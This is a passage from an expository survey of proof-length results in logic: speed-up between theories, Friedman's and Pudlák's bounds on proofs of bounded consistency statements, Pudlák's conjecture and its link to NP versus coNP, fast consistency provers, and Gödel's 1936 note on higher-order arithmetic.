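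P² + R² = 0

has no solution. The argument of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski still works when ψ is restricted to statements of this form, because no algorithm can decide which equations PA + ¬Con(PA) proves to be unsolvable. So for every computable f, there is a polynomial equation that PA proves to have no solution, but only by a proof longer than f allows. The content is still that of a disjunction, but the sentence is of a kind that number theorists study.

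Another approach is to choose the set of sentences first and then look for speed-up within it. In *A theorem on shortening the length of proof in formal systems of arithmetic*, Di Paola (1975) took the instances F(0), F(1), F(2), … of a single formula and compared the lengths of their proofs in T and in T + S, where S is a sentence undecided in T. The formula represents a set A of numbers in T, meaning that T proves F(n) exactly when n belongs to A, and a program can list the members of A.

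The disjunction argument also works here. Let A be an undecidable set, such as the set of numbers of halting programs, and let F(x) represent A in T + ¬S. T proves F(n) ∨ S exactly when T + ¬S proves F(n), so F(x) ∨ S represents A in T. In T + S, every instance F(n) ∨ S has a three-line proof from the axiom S. A computable bound on the lengths of the shortest T-proofs of these instances, where they exist, would let us decide A.

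If we use the ordinary formula for "program n halts" instead, the speed-up has a computable bound, provided that T + S never proves that a program halts when it does not. To find the bound for m, we list the programs that T + S can prove to halt using at most m symbols. Since they all halt, we can run each one to the end and turn the record of its run into a proof in T. The length of the longest of these proofs is the bound, which may be enormous. This method does not work for statements that a program never halts or that an equation has no solution, because there is no finished run to turn into a proof.

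Royer's *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* (1989) gives a criterion that covers all these cases. Let U be a theory stronger than T, and let A now be any set of theorems of T. U has speed-up over T within A beyond every computable bound if and only if no program can list every sentence provable in U but not in T without also listing a member of A.

To see why, suppose first that some computable f bounds the proof lengths within A. A program can then go through the theorems of U and list those with no proof in T within the limit set by f. The list includes everything that U proves and T does not, and no member of A. Now suppose instead that a program produces such a list. Given m, we take each sentence that has a proof of at most m symbols in U, and we search for a proof of it in T while waiting for it to appear on the list. One of the two must happen. Members of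 A never appear on the list, so we find a proof in T for each of them, and the longest proof we find is a bound.

It follows that every set of theorems that a program can recognise has a computable bound. If a program can tell which sentences are in A, it can list all the others, and that list meets the description. A program can recognise each family of sentences δ_f(n), so each family exceeds its own f but not every computable function. These results show that the speed-up is not confined to visible disjunctions, but not that it occurs among theorems that mathematicians care about. Martin Davis, quoted in Friedman's *length of proofs* (1998), could only hope that strong axioms of set theory would give short, neat proofs of theorems that have clumsy ones.

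### Whether a proof needed the axiom

Suppose a reasoner has a short proof of φ in T + α but would rather not rely on α, so it wants to know whether T alone proves φ. If T does, an exhaustive search in T will eventually find a proof, but the length of the short proof gives no computable limit on how far to search.

Carl (2018) proved in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* that if T + ¬α is undecidable, no algorithm can determine from a proof in T + α whether T alone proves the same sentence. Carl derives this from Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem. With such an algorithm, we could take all proofs of at most m symbols in T + α, keep the conclusions that T also proves, find a proof of each in T, and so compute a bound on the length of proofs in T that the theorem rules out.

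Disjunctions give a shorter proof, similar to the direct one in *Structures Associated with Real Closed Fields and the Axiom of Choice* (2014). For any ψ, T + α proves α ∨ ψ in three lines. An algorithm that could decide whether α ∨ ψ is provable in T without α would also decide whether T + ¬α proves ψ.

Mathematicians often ask whether a theorem needs the axiom of choice. Carl's result implies that, if ZF is consistent, no algorithm can answer this for every theorem of ZF with choice. The same is true of large cardinal axioms that are consistent with ordinary set theory. These axioms assert that there are infinite sets so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. In arithmetic, logicians grade induction by the number of alternating blocks of quantifiers in the formulas to which it applies. No algorithm can find, for every theorem of PA, the lowest grade that suffices to prove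 it.

A reasoner who doubts α can still use the short proof, because the deduction theorem converts it into a proof in T of "if α, then φ" that is longer by at most a constant factor. The reasoner can accept this conditional without deciding whether α is true or whether T proves φ.

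## Statements that a theory has no short contradiction

Logicians almost never know how long the shortest proof of a particular sentence must be. The one exception Pudlak names is the bounded consistency statement Con_T(n), which states that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. It is weaker than Con(T), which is equivalent to "Con_T(x) for every x". With n written in binary, the sentence has on the order of log n symbols. Checking all strings of at most n symbols settles whether Con_T(n) is true, so a consistent T that contains Q proves Con_T(n) for every n.

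Somebody might want to prove these sentences, unlike the disjunctions in Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic who attaches no meaning to statements about all proofs, however long, but does care whether PA has a contradiction that a person could write down. A proof of Con_PA(n), with n near the limit of what people can write, might persuade her to stop looking for such a contradiction. The proof would have to use principles she accepts and be short enough to write down.

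The exhaustive proof is far too long, because the number of strings to check is exponential in n. Timothy Chow considered the case n = 2^1000 in a message that Urquhart (2018) answered in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*. Checking every string would take something like c^(2^1000) steps for some constant c. Chow thought it plausible, but not clear, that PA can prove the statement for n = 2^1000 in fewer than 2^1000 symbols. The approach he could see, using the ordinals that logicians use to prove PA consistent, looked as if it might take many more symbols.

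### A finite version of Gödel's second theorem

By Gödel's second theorem, T has no proof of Con(T). In an unpublished manuscript of 1979, Harvey Friedman proved a counterpart for Con_T(n). If T is consistent, contains Q and has axioms that an efficient algorithm can recognise, then there is an ε > 0 such that

||Con_T(n)||_T ≥ n^ε

for every n. Since the sentence has only about log n symbols, its shortest proof in T is exponentially longer than the sentence.

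The argument is Gödel's, with a count of symbols added. Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, uses a function h such that if T has a proof of φ with at most m symbols, then T proves the statement "φ has a proof in T of at most m symbols" in at most h(m) symbols. The longer proof records a line-by-line check of the original one. A computer can check a proof in time polynomial in its length, and Pudlak shows that the record of such a computation can be turned into a proof of polynomial length even in Q. So h(m) grows no faster than some power m^k.

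Given n, choose m a little below n^(1/k), so that h(m) + m and a few more symbols come to at most n. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence δ that T proves equivalent to "δ has no proof in T of at most m symbols". As before, every proof of δ in T has more than m symbols, because a shorter one would lead to a contradiction. That contradiction would contain the proof of δ and a confirmation, in at most h(m) symbols, that the proof exists, so it would have at most n symbols. Con_T(n) rules out such a contradiction and therefore implies δ.

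T can carry out this reasoning briefly. It involves no checking of strings, and the numbers n and m enter it only through the expressions for them, so the proof of "if Con_T(n), then δ" has at most (log n)^c symbols for some constant c. Anyone with a short proof of Con_T(n) in T could extend it to a short proof of δ. Up to a constant factor in the last term,

m < ||δ||_T ≤ ||Con_T(n)||_T + (log n)^c,

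and ||Con_T(n)||_T is at least m minus a negligible amount.

The exponent depends on h. In 1979 Friedman took h(m) to be m² and used it twice, which gave a bound of about n^(1/4). In 2017 he found that using it once is enough, which raises the bound to n^(1/2). He also thought by then that the true length needed to confirm a proof is much closer to m than to m². As with δ(N), the argument requires only that T have no contradiction of at most n symbols. So if Con_T(n) is true, T has no proof of it shorter than the bound, even if T has a contradiction much longer than n symbols.

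Gödel's theorem follows from Friedman's. By the same counting of symbols as with ∀x δ(x), a proof of Con(T) in T would yield proofs of Con_T(n) shorter than n^ε for large n, which Friedman's theorem rules out. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* calls this an unnatural way to prove Gödel's theorem, but reports that estimates of this kind have ruled out one approach to separating two weak theories of arithmetic.

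### Truth for formulas of limited depth

Friedman asked whether Con_T(n) has proofs in T whose length is polynomial in n. Pudlak proved in 1986 that it does if T has finitely many axioms and is sequential, although the analogy with Gödel's theorem might suggest that no proof of reasonable length exists. A sequential theory contains Q and can code finite sequences of its objects so that any sequence can be extended by any object. Very weak fragments of arithmetic and set theory are sequential. The result also covers PA and ZF, whose infinitely many axioms follow a few fixed patterns.

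The usual way to prove a theory consistent is to show that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. The full argument cannot be carried out within T, because by Tarski's theorem no formula in T's language defines truth for all of T's sentences. But a proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, so it is enough to define truth for formulas of depth at most n, where depth is the maximum number of logical symbols nested inside one another.

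Let Tr_n be a formula that defines truth up to depth n. Tr_0 deals with formulas that contain no logical symbols, such as equations. Tr_(n+1) comes from Tr_n by clauses like these:

- "not A" is true if A is not true;
- "if A, then B" is true if A is not true or B is true;
- "A(x) for all x" is true if A is true for every value of x.

These clauses mention the truth of simpler formulas four times. If we wrote them out literally, Tr_n would contain 4^n copies of Tr_0, and proofs about it would be exponentially long.

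The remedy is to rewrite the clauses so that Tr_n occurs only once. For example, "R(a) and R(b)" is equivalent to "for every x, if x is a or x is b, then R(x)", which mentions R once. This fails when one occurrence is negated and the other is not. Robert Solovay avoided this problem by defining the relation "A has truth value v", so that the truth and falsity of A are both positive statements, with different values of v. The length of Tr_n then grows roughly in proportion to n, and T can prove in polynomially many symbols that Tr_n obeys the clauses. Daoud and Pakhomov use the same kind of rewriting to keep their formulas short.

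Let P(x) be the formula "every line of every proof in T with at most x symbols and formulas of depth at most n is true". P(0) holds because there are no such proofs. P(x) implies P(x + 1) because the last line of a longer proof is either an axiom or follows by a rule from lines that are already true. If T is PA, it must also show that the induction axioms up to depth n are true, which it does by applying induction to Tr_n. These arguments take a number of symbols polynomial in n. Starting from P(0) and applying the step from x to x + 1 n times gives P(n). Since 0 = 1 is not true, no proof of at most n symbols ends in it, which is Con_T(n).

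For n = 1,000 and an alphabet of twenty signs, the exhaustive proof must check more than 10^1301 strings. The proof by truth definitions takes a thousand similar steps, because each step covers all proofs of a given length.

The shorter proof is less convincing to someone who doubts T, because it uses the axioms of T to establish that those axioms are true, whereas the exhaustive proof uses only the axioms of Q. If PA had a contradiction of fewer than n symbols, it would still prove Con_PA(n), because an inconsistent theory proves everything. Someone who doubts PA would want a proof in a weaker theory. Logicians expect such proofs to be much longer, although *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) still treats a central case as a conjecture.

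The polynomial bound might not extend to every theory with infinitely many axioms. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* shows how to add infinitely many axioms to a given theory, each stating that a particular number does not code a contradiction in some much stronger theory. If a related conjecture is true, the enlarged theory has no polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency.

### How close the two bounds are

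In 1987 Pudlak nearly closed the gap between the lower and upper bounds for first-order logic with Rosser's C-rule added. Under this rule, once a proof has shown that some object has a property, one may name such an object c and assume that c has the property. In this system every proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least on the order of n/(log n)² symbols. If T is also sequential and has finitely many axioms, some proof has on the order of n symbols.

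The C-rule appears to shorten some proofs, but Pudlak could not prove a speed-up over the ordinary calculus. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* says that the lower bound probably holds for natural deduction too, because natural deduction also allows reasoning about an object without restating its defining property on every line.

The linear upper bound comes from a more efficient version of the truth-definition argument. The proofs about truth for formulas of depth up to d need only on the order of d² symbols. Any contradiction of n symbols can be converted into one whose formulas have depth at most about √n. Taking d to be about √n is therefore enough, and the proofs then need on the order of n symbols.

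There is also a shorter way to get from P(0) to P(n) than going one step at a time. Let J(x) be the formula "for every z, if P(z), then P(z + x)". J holds of 0 and passes from x to x + 1, just as P does. But if J holds of x and of y, it also holds of x + y, because P(z) implies P(z + x), which implies P(z + x + y). A similar construction yields a property that is also closed under multiplication. We can then build n from its binary expression with about log n additions and multiplications. This part of the proof needs on the order of (log n)² symbols, not counting those needed to state P and prove the step from P(x) to P(x + 1).

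The same shortcut, combined with the lower bound, strengthens Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves that some property J holds of 0, and that J holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. In a theory with little induction, this may not be enough to prove that J holds of every number. Even so, T cannot prove that Con_T(x) holds for every x with property J. If it could, Con_T(n) would have a proof of at most a power of log n symbols, because J(n) has one, and this would contradict the lower bound.

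A stronger theory can sometimes prove such a restricted consistency statement about a weaker one. *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size* (2026) uses this to show that adding a form of Ramsey's theorem to a weak theory shortens some proofs by more than any fixed number of iterated exponentials.

In Chow's case, n is 2^1000 and log n is 1,000, so dividing n by (log n)^2 gives a lower bound of about 10^295 symbols, up to an unknown constant factor. Urquhart cited this bound in his reply. It does not settle whether PA has a proof of fewer than 2^1000 symbols (about 10^301), but unless the constant is extraordinarily small, any proof would be too long for anyone to write.

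More generally, a reasoner with a proof budget of B symbols can prove within T, at best, that T has no contradiction of up to about B · (log B)² symbols, again ignoring a constant factor. For a budget of a billion symbols, (log B)² is about 900, so by the same estimate the reasoner can rule out contradictions at most about 900 times as long as the longest proof it could write. If it is confident of Con_PA(2^1000), as most mathematicians are, that confidence cannot come from a proof in PA.

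### What the axiom Con(T) saves

In T + Con(T), we obtain Con_T(n) by substituting n for x in "Con_T(x) for every x". The proof has on the order of log n symbols, against at least n^ε in T. As with the self-referential sentences, a fast-growing function f makes the gap larger. Let Con_T(f(n)) be the sentence "there is a number y that is the value of f at n, and Con_T(y)". Pudlak shows that, for suitable f and large n,

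||Con_T(f(n))||_(T+Con(T)) ≤ C · log n, but ||Con_T(f(n))||_T ≥ f(n)^ε,

where C and ε are positive constants and ε may be smaller than before. T must contain enough arithmetic and must prove that f is total. It must also have reasonably short proofs of the individual values of f. This last condition is mild, because every computable function lies below another whose values are easy to check.

To see why the proof in T must be so long, let m be the value of f(n). T can prove that f(n) = m in at most a power of log m symbols. A proof of Con_T(f(n)) can therefore be turned into a proof of Con_T(m) by adding few symbols, and every proof of Con_T(m) has at least m^ε symbols. A proof of Con_T(m) can be turned into a proof of Con_T(f(n)) in the same way. PA has a proof of Con_PA(m) whose length is polynomial in m, so the length of its shortest proof of Con_PA(f(n)) lies between two fixed powers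 of f(n).

Take f(n) = 2^(2^n) and n = 10. Then f(n) is 2^1024, or about 1.8 × 10^308. The theorem guarantees some positive exponent ε, and the lower limit for n = 10 depends heavily on which one it is:

| Exponent ε | Lower limit f(n)^ε at n = 10 | Lower limit at n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 10^154 | about 10^157,826 |
| 1/4 | about 10^77 | about 10^78,913 |
| 1/100 | about 1,200 | about 10^3,156 |

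If ε were 1/100, the theorem would allow a proof in T of about 1,200 symbols at n = 10, which might be shorter than the proof in T + Con(T). By n = 20, the proof in T would be too long to write out for any of these exponents, while the proof in T + Con(T) would grow by only a few symbols, because 20 has just one more binary digit than 10. The theorem establishes how fast the gap grows, but it gives no definite bound for any particular n until someone works out the constants.

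With the C-rule, the sharper bound at n = 10 is 2^1024 divided by 1,024², or about 10^302, again times an unknown constant. The constant would have to be about 10^(-290) to reduce this bound to a trillion symbols. In 1979, Friedman tried to obtain actual numbers for formal systems close to mathematical practice. In 2017, he described the state of that project as unclear and considered it important future research.

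This gap is smaller than the one in Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, which also covers functions f that T cannot prove total. But here we know which sentences have the shorter proofs and how fast the difference in length grows.

### Proving that a proof exists

Without any new axiom, T has a short proof that Con_T(f(n)) is provable in T. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including Con_T(y) for any y. If T is consistent, checking every string of at most y symbols finds no contradiction, and this check amounts to a proof of Con_T(y). T can formalise this reasoning once for all y and then apply it to f(n), so its proof that Con_T(f(n)) is provable has only on the order of log n symbols. Every proof of Con_T(f(n)) itself has at least f(n)^ε symbols. Parikh had noticed this effect with self-referential sentences, and here the gap has a definite size.

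*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) strengthens the first half of this. For suitable T, an algorithm constructs a proof of Con_T(n) in time polynomial in n. A weak theory of arithmetic proves that, for every n, the algorithm outputs a correct proof of Con_T(n). But T does not prove "Con_T(n) for every n", because that statement is Con(T).

The effect also occurs with sentences that are not about consistency. Pudlák reports an example that he found with Petr Hájek and Franco Montagna in 1993. Here 2_n denotes a tower of n twos, so 2_3 is 16, 2_4 is 65,536 and 2_5 is 2^65,536. In a weak arithmetic that does not prove exponentiation total, every proof of the sentence "the number 2^(2_n) exists" has at least on the order of 2_n symbols, but a proof that the sentence is provable needs only polynomially many symbols in n.

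A person who has read a short proof that φ is provable in T would ordinarily accept φ. Making the same inference in T requires the implication "if T proves φ, then φ". When φ is 0 = 1, this implication is equivalent to Con(T), so a consistent T that contains PA does not prove it. Martin Löb showed that T proves the implication only when it already proves φ.

T proves Con_T(f(n)), so for this φ it also proves the implication from "φ is provable" to φ. But T has no short proof of this implication, because combining one with the short proof that φ is provable would give a short proof of φ, which does not exist.

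Parikh's rule of inference allows one to infer φ from the statement that φ has a proof in PA. Henk and Pakhomov (2016), in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, explain that adding the rule gives PA no new theorems, since whenever PA proves that φ has a proof, φ does have one. But the rule makes some proofs much shorter. With it, Con_PA(f(n)) has a proof of on the order of log n symbols, as it does with the axiom Con(PA). PA cannot prove that the rule adds no new theorems.

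*Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018), which calls provability with this rule "fast provability", shows that the rule adds no theorems to T if T never proves that a search succeeds when it does not. Consistency alone is not enough, and the counterexample is again PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory proves that it has a proof of 0 = 1, from which Parikh's rule would derive 0 = 1. But even when T is this theory, each sentence Con_T(f(n)) is true, because T is consistent. A reasoner who is confident that T is consistent can therefore accept Con_T(f(n)) without adopting Parikh's rule for all sentences.

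## Whether a theory can cheaply vouch for a stronger one

A proof in T that T has no short contradiction cannot reassure anyone who doubts T. A proof in S that S + φ is consistent would reassure someone who already accepts S and is considering φ as a further axiom, but no such proof exists if S is consistent. Any contradiction in S is also a contradiction in S + φ, so a proof of Con(S + φ) in S would yield a proof of Con(S), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* presents the important point of Gödel's theorem as the fact that no theory can prove the consistency of all the others.

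S may still prove Con_(S+φ)(n), which states that S + φ has no proof of at most n symbols that ends in a contradiction. If S + φ is consistent, S can prove this for each n by checking every string of at most n symbols, but that proof is exponentially long in n. The question is whether S also has short proofs, where "short" here and below means polynomial in n. Every theory in this section contains a weak theory of arithmetic and, except where noted, has axioms that an efficient algorithm can recognise.

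### What short proofs would be worth

Suppose S has short proofs of Con_(S+φ)(n). The reasoner finds a proof in S + φ, m symbols long, that some propositional formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment of truth values to its variables. If some assignment made the formula false, a short calculation in S would show it, and S + φ would have a contradiction whose length n is polynomial in m. S has a short proof of this conditional and a short proof that there is no such contradiction. So S has a proof, of length polynomial in m, that the formula is a tautology. The reasoner can therefore use the result without accepting φ, and φ shortens proofs that formulas are tautologies by at most a polynomial.

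The argument works for any bounded sentence, but the proof in S must also allow for the length of the calculation that would refute the sentence if it were false. If the sentence is Con_S(f(n)) and f grows fast, that calculation might have to check a contradiction f(n) symbols long, so the axiom Con(S) can still shorten proofs enormously. For a statement about all numbers, the guarantee is only partial. If S + φ proves that an equation has no solution, then for large n, Con_(S+φ)(n) implies that any solution has more digits than some fixed power of n.

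Each n needs its own proof, and the proofs get longer as n grows. Even taken together, they do not give a proof in S of Con(S + φ).

### Translating contradictions

S has short proofs of Con_(S+φ)(n) if it can efficiently interpret S + φ. An interpretation is a translation of sentences that respects the rules of logic and turns every axiom of S + φ into a theorem of S. Gödel used one in 1938 to show that adding the axiom of choice to ZF creates no new contradiction. He read "set" as "constructible set", a set built in stages by explicit definitions. Under this reading, ZF proves all its own axioms and the axiom of choice.

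An argument by Emil Jeřábek turns such translations into short proofs. The translation converts a contradiction of n symbols in S + φ into one of at most p(n) symbols in S, for some polynomial p. S can prove that the conversion works, so it has short proofs of

Con_S(p(n)) → Con_(S+φ)(n).

If S is PA or ZF, or is sequential with finitely many axioms, it also has short proofs of Con_S(p(n)). The two together give short proofs of Con_(S+φ)(n). So ZF has short proofs that ZF with choice has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols, although the axiom of choice shortens the proofs of some theorems of ZF beyond any computable bound.

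*Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, by Hunter Monroe, proves that if a theory S has short proofs of its own bounded consistency, and the weak theory of arithmetic S¹₂ proves "if S is consistent, then S + φ is consistent", then S also has short proofs of Con_(S+φ)(n). This does not require a translation. S¹₂ can prove a function total only if the function's values are at most polynomially longer than its inputs. By a theorem of Parikh, if S¹₂ proves that S is inconsistent whenever S + φ is, then for each proof of a contradiction in S + φ, S has one that is at most polynomially longer.

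The paper's July 2026 version stated this theorem for sequential theories with finitely many axioms and allowed the proof of relative consistency to use elementary arithmetic, which proves exponentiation total. Parikh's theorem does not apply there, because the contradiction in S might be exponentially longer. The later version leaves open whether a proof in elementary arithmetic is enough.

The theorem also applies to false axioms. Let φ state that S is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S + φ is consistent if S is, and S¹₂ can prove this implication. So S has short proofs that S + φ has no contradiction of up to n symbols, even though φ is false. Such proofs rule out short contradictions, but they are not evidence that the added axiom is true.

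### Short proofs without a proof of relative consistency

Monroe's July version conjectured a converse, called Higher Relative Consistency. Under this conjecture, for a true φ, S has short proofs of Con_(S+φ)(n) only if elementary arithmetic proves that S + φ is consistent if S is. Together with the theorem as then stated, this would have given an exact criterion for sequential theories with finitely many axioms. The later version refutes the conjecture with a sentence that Pavel Hrubeš had constructed.

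Let S be sequential with finitely many axioms, and let T be any consistent theory that contains S. Hrubeš's sentence φ is equivalent to "for every proof of φ in T, there is a refutation of φ in S that is at most exponentially longer". This sentence is true, but T does not prove it. S has short proofs of Con_(S+φ)(n), the statement that S has no refutation of φ with at most n symbols. Suppose there were such a refutation. A check of fewer than n strings gives a proof in S that T has no proof of φ shorter than log n. Any proof of φ in T is therefore long enough for the refutation to fall within the exponential limit, which makes φ true. S would then both prove and refute φ, giving a contradiction of length polynomial in n. S has a short proof that it has no such contradiction, so it also has a short proof of Con_(S+φ)(n).

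Now take T to be S + Con(S), where S contains elementary arithmetic. If elementary arithmetic proved that S + φ is consistent if S is, then S + Con(S) would prove Con(S + φ). But Con(S + φ) implies φ, because if φ were false, a finite calculation in S would refute φ. So S + Con(S) would prove φ, but by Hrubeš's construction it does not. No known criterion separates the axioms with short proofs from those without.

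Hrubeš designed his sentence for the purpose. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, found a more natural example, a weakened form of Con(PA). Let PA_x be PA with induction restricted to formulas with at most x alternating blocks of quantifiers. Let F be a certain computable function that grows so fast that PA cannot prove it total, although PA proves that F(n) exists for each particular n. The slow consistency statement is

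"for every x, if F(x) exists, then PA_x is consistent".

F(x) exists for every x, so the condition excludes nothing, but PA cannot prove that F(x) always exists. Henk and Pakhomov report that adding slow consistency to PA gives a theory strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA) in strength.

Freund and Pakhomov proved that PA has short proofs that PA with slow consistency has no contradiction of up to n symbols. They first showed, in a weak fragment of PA, that for every x, if F(x) exists, then PA with slow consistency has no contradiction of up to x symbols. They then needed a short proof in PA that F(n) exists. Calculating F(n) would take far too long, so they adapted Gentzen's method of induction along infinite ordinals, which applies induction to a more complex formula at each of about n stages. The formulas would double in size at each stage, but the rewriting used in the truth definitions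 for Con_T(n) keeps the proof's length polynomial in n. The result does not rely on translating the stronger theory into PA, because PA does not interpret PA with slow consistency, as Monroe's July version notes.

### Pudlák's conjecture

In 1986, Pudlák asked the corresponding question about ordinary rather than slow consistency: does S have short proofs of the bounded consistency of S + Con(S)? He conjectured that it does not. The method of Freund and Pakhomov cannot refute this conjecture, because if PA proved "for every x, if F(x) exists, then PA + Con(PA) has no contradiction of at most x symbols", then PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency.

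*Incompleteness in the finite domain* supports the conjecture by showing what would follow if it failed for every theory. Suppose R has short proofs of the bounded consistency of S, and S has short proofs of the bounded consistency of T. Then R has short proofs of the bounded consistency of T. If T had a contradiction with n symbols, S could prove both that the contradiction exists and that it does not, so S would have a contradiction of length polynomial in n. R has short proofs that S has no contradiction of that length. So if every S had short proofs of the bounded consistency of S + Con(S), every S would also have them for the theory that results from adding a consistency axiom any fixed number of times.

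Proving the conjecture would settle two open problems about computation, whether NP = coNP and whether P = NP. A yes-or-no problem is in P if an efficient algorithm solves it. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check efficiently, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology is in coNP, because an assignment that makes the formula false certifies a "no". A propositional proof system is any format for proving tautologies in which an algorithm can check the proofs efficiently. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in 1979 that NP = coNP exactly when some propositional proof system has, for every tautology, a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the tautology.

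Suppose there is such a P₀. Let S be a weak theory of arithmetic with one extra axiom, "every formula with a proof in P₀ is a tautology". For any consistent T, we can express Con_T(n) as a propositional formula of polynomial size. Its variables stand for the digits of a string, and it is true when the string is not a proof of a contradiction in T. Since T is consistent, the formula is a tautology, so it has a short proof in P₀. We can check that proof in S and apply the extra axiom to get a short proof of Con_T(n). So S has short proofs of the bounded consistency of every consistent theory, including S + Con(S), and Pudlák's conjecture is false for S.

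Therefore, if the conjecture holds for every S, NP ≠ coNP. This implies P ≠ NP, because an efficient algorithm for a problem identifies "no" instances as efficiently as "yes" instances, so P = NP would make NP and coNP equal. Proving the conjecture for PA alone would not be enough, since NP could equal coNP even if PA had no short way to use the certificates.

### Fast consistency provers

The theory built from P₀ is an example of what Joosten (2006), in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*, calls a fast consistency prover. This is a consistent theory S such that, for every other consistent theory T, some polynomial p satisfies

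||Con_T(n)||_S ≤ p(n) for every n.

It is hard to believe that such an S exists. T might be set theory with enormous large cardinals, and it is not obvious how S could handle so strong a theory except by checking every string. But the hypothetical S above is weak arithmetic plus the soundness of one system for proving tautologies, so it is not strong in the usual sense.

Jan Krajíček and Pudlák proved in 1989 that a fast consistency prover exists exactly when there is an optimal propositional proof system, one whose shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. The construction above still works if P₀ is only optimal, because for each T we can design a system that accepts the formulas for Con_T(n) immediately, and P₀'s shortest proofs of them are at most polynomially longer. Conversely, a fast consistency prover gives us an optimal system if we count its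 proofs that a formula is a tautology as proofs of the formula. This follows from the argument about tautologies and S + φ. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) adds that if an optimal system exists, the fast consistency prover can be a theory with only true axioms.

Pudlák's conjecture implies that no optimal system exists, but it is more specific. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) points out that for no optimal system to exist, each S need only lack short proofs for some theory, whereas Pudlák names the theory, S + Con(S).

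Joosten proved that there are no fast consistency provers if we allow theories whose axioms an algorithm can list but perhaps not recognise. For every S with only true theorems, there is another such theory T for which S cannot prove Con_T(n) once n is 3 or more, so no computable function bounds the length of these proofs. The axioms of T are the theorems of S and every sentence of the form "if S proves ψ, then ψ". If S is inconsistent, 0 = 1 is a theorem of S and therefore an axiom of T. So to prove that T has no contradiction of three symbols, S would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

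This trick depends on building a search for proofs in S into the test for what counts as an axiom. When axioms are easy to recognise, checking every string gives a proof of at most exponential length, and nobody knows whether a fast consistency prover exists. Nobody has ruled out even Robinson arithmetic. As a step towards proving that none exist, Joosten conjectured that for every S and every exponent k there is a T for which the proofs in S are longer than n^k. It is also unknown whether a fast consistency prover could exist if NP ≠ coNP. A stricter definition requires the same polynomial to work for every T, with an allowance for how long T's axioms take to recognise. Joosten showed that a theory meeting this definition exists exactly when NP = coNP.

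### Where the hard cases would be

The second theorem in Monroe's 2026 paper concerns the true axioms B_k, each of which gives the exact busy beaver value for machines with k internal states. If S has no short proofs of Con_(S+φ)(n) for some true φ, then for every large enough k, S also has no short proofs of the bounded consistency of S¹₂ with B_k and the totality of exponentiation added as axioms.

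To prove this, Monroe considers a machine that searches for a contradiction in S + φ. If k is at least the machine's number of states, B_k gives a time by which the machine must halt if it ever does. A finite calculation shows that the machine is still running after that time, so the theory with B_k proves Con(S + φ). Any contradiction in S + φ therefore yields a contradiction in the theory with B_k that is at most polynomially longer. If S had short proofs ruling out a contradiction in the theory with B_k, it would also have short proofs ruling out one in S + φ. The theorem does not establish that any hard φ exists. Its July version did not use the axiom about exponentiation, and whether the axiom can be avoided is now open.

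If there is no optimal proof system, every consistent theory S has a stronger theory T whose bounded consistency has no short proofs in S. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (Monroe, 2023) shows that, for the same S and T and any sentence ψ that T does not prove, S also has no short proofs that T lacks a proof of ψ with at most n symbols. A proof of a contradiction in T slightly shorter than n symbols could be extended to a proof of ψ, so ruling out the proof of ψ would also rule out the contradiction.

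There are many suitable sentences ψ. Most long strings of digits have no description even half as long as themselves, but Gregory Chaitin showed that a theory with only true theorems can prove this of only finitely many strings. Monroe conjectures in a 2026 paper that, for long enough strings, S needs exponentially long proofs of the bounded consistency of S with such a fact added as an axiom.

If S contains elementary arithmetic and has no short proofs of Con_(S+φ)(n), then S cannot prove that it has none. An inconsistent S would have short proofs of everything, so the statement that these proofs do not exist implies Con(S), which a consistent S cannot prove. A reasoner working in S can search for short proofs that S + φ is consistent up to a given proof length, but it would have to accept a stronger theory to learn that there are none.

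## Higher-order arithmetic and proofs counted in lines

In a two-page note of 1936, Gödel compared theories that differ in the kinds of objects they describe. First-order arithmetic, of which PA is the standard version, has variables only for numbers. Second-order arithmetic also has variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. For each kind of set, comprehension axioms state that every formula determines the set of objects that satisfy it. Let Z_i be arithmetic of order i, so Z_1 is PA.

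Gödel announced that, for every computable function f, infinitely many theorems of Z_i have proofs of some length l in Z_(i+1) but no proof of length f(l) or less in Z_i. He wrote that moving up one order shortens infinitely many known proofs "by an extraordinary amount" (translation quoted in Ketland 2005, *Some more curious inferences*).

If we measure length in symbols, the speed-up of Z_(i+1) over Z_i follows from Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, because Z_(i+1) proves a sentence that Z_i does not. PA cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but Z_2 can, by describing the set of codes of true sentences, so Z_2 proves Con(PA). Similarly, each Z_(i+1) proves Con(Z_i). *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) credits Andrzej Mostowski with a proof for symbols as early as 1952. Gödel himself measured length in lines and never gave a proof.

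### Infinitely many proofs with k lines

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument does not work when proof length is counted in lines. The argument uses the three-line proof of α ∨ ψ from the axiom α, which exists whatever ψ is. If f bounded the number of lines, every such disjunction provable in T would have a proof in T of at most f(3) lines. But we could not check all proofs of at most f(3) lines, because a line can be arbitrarily long.

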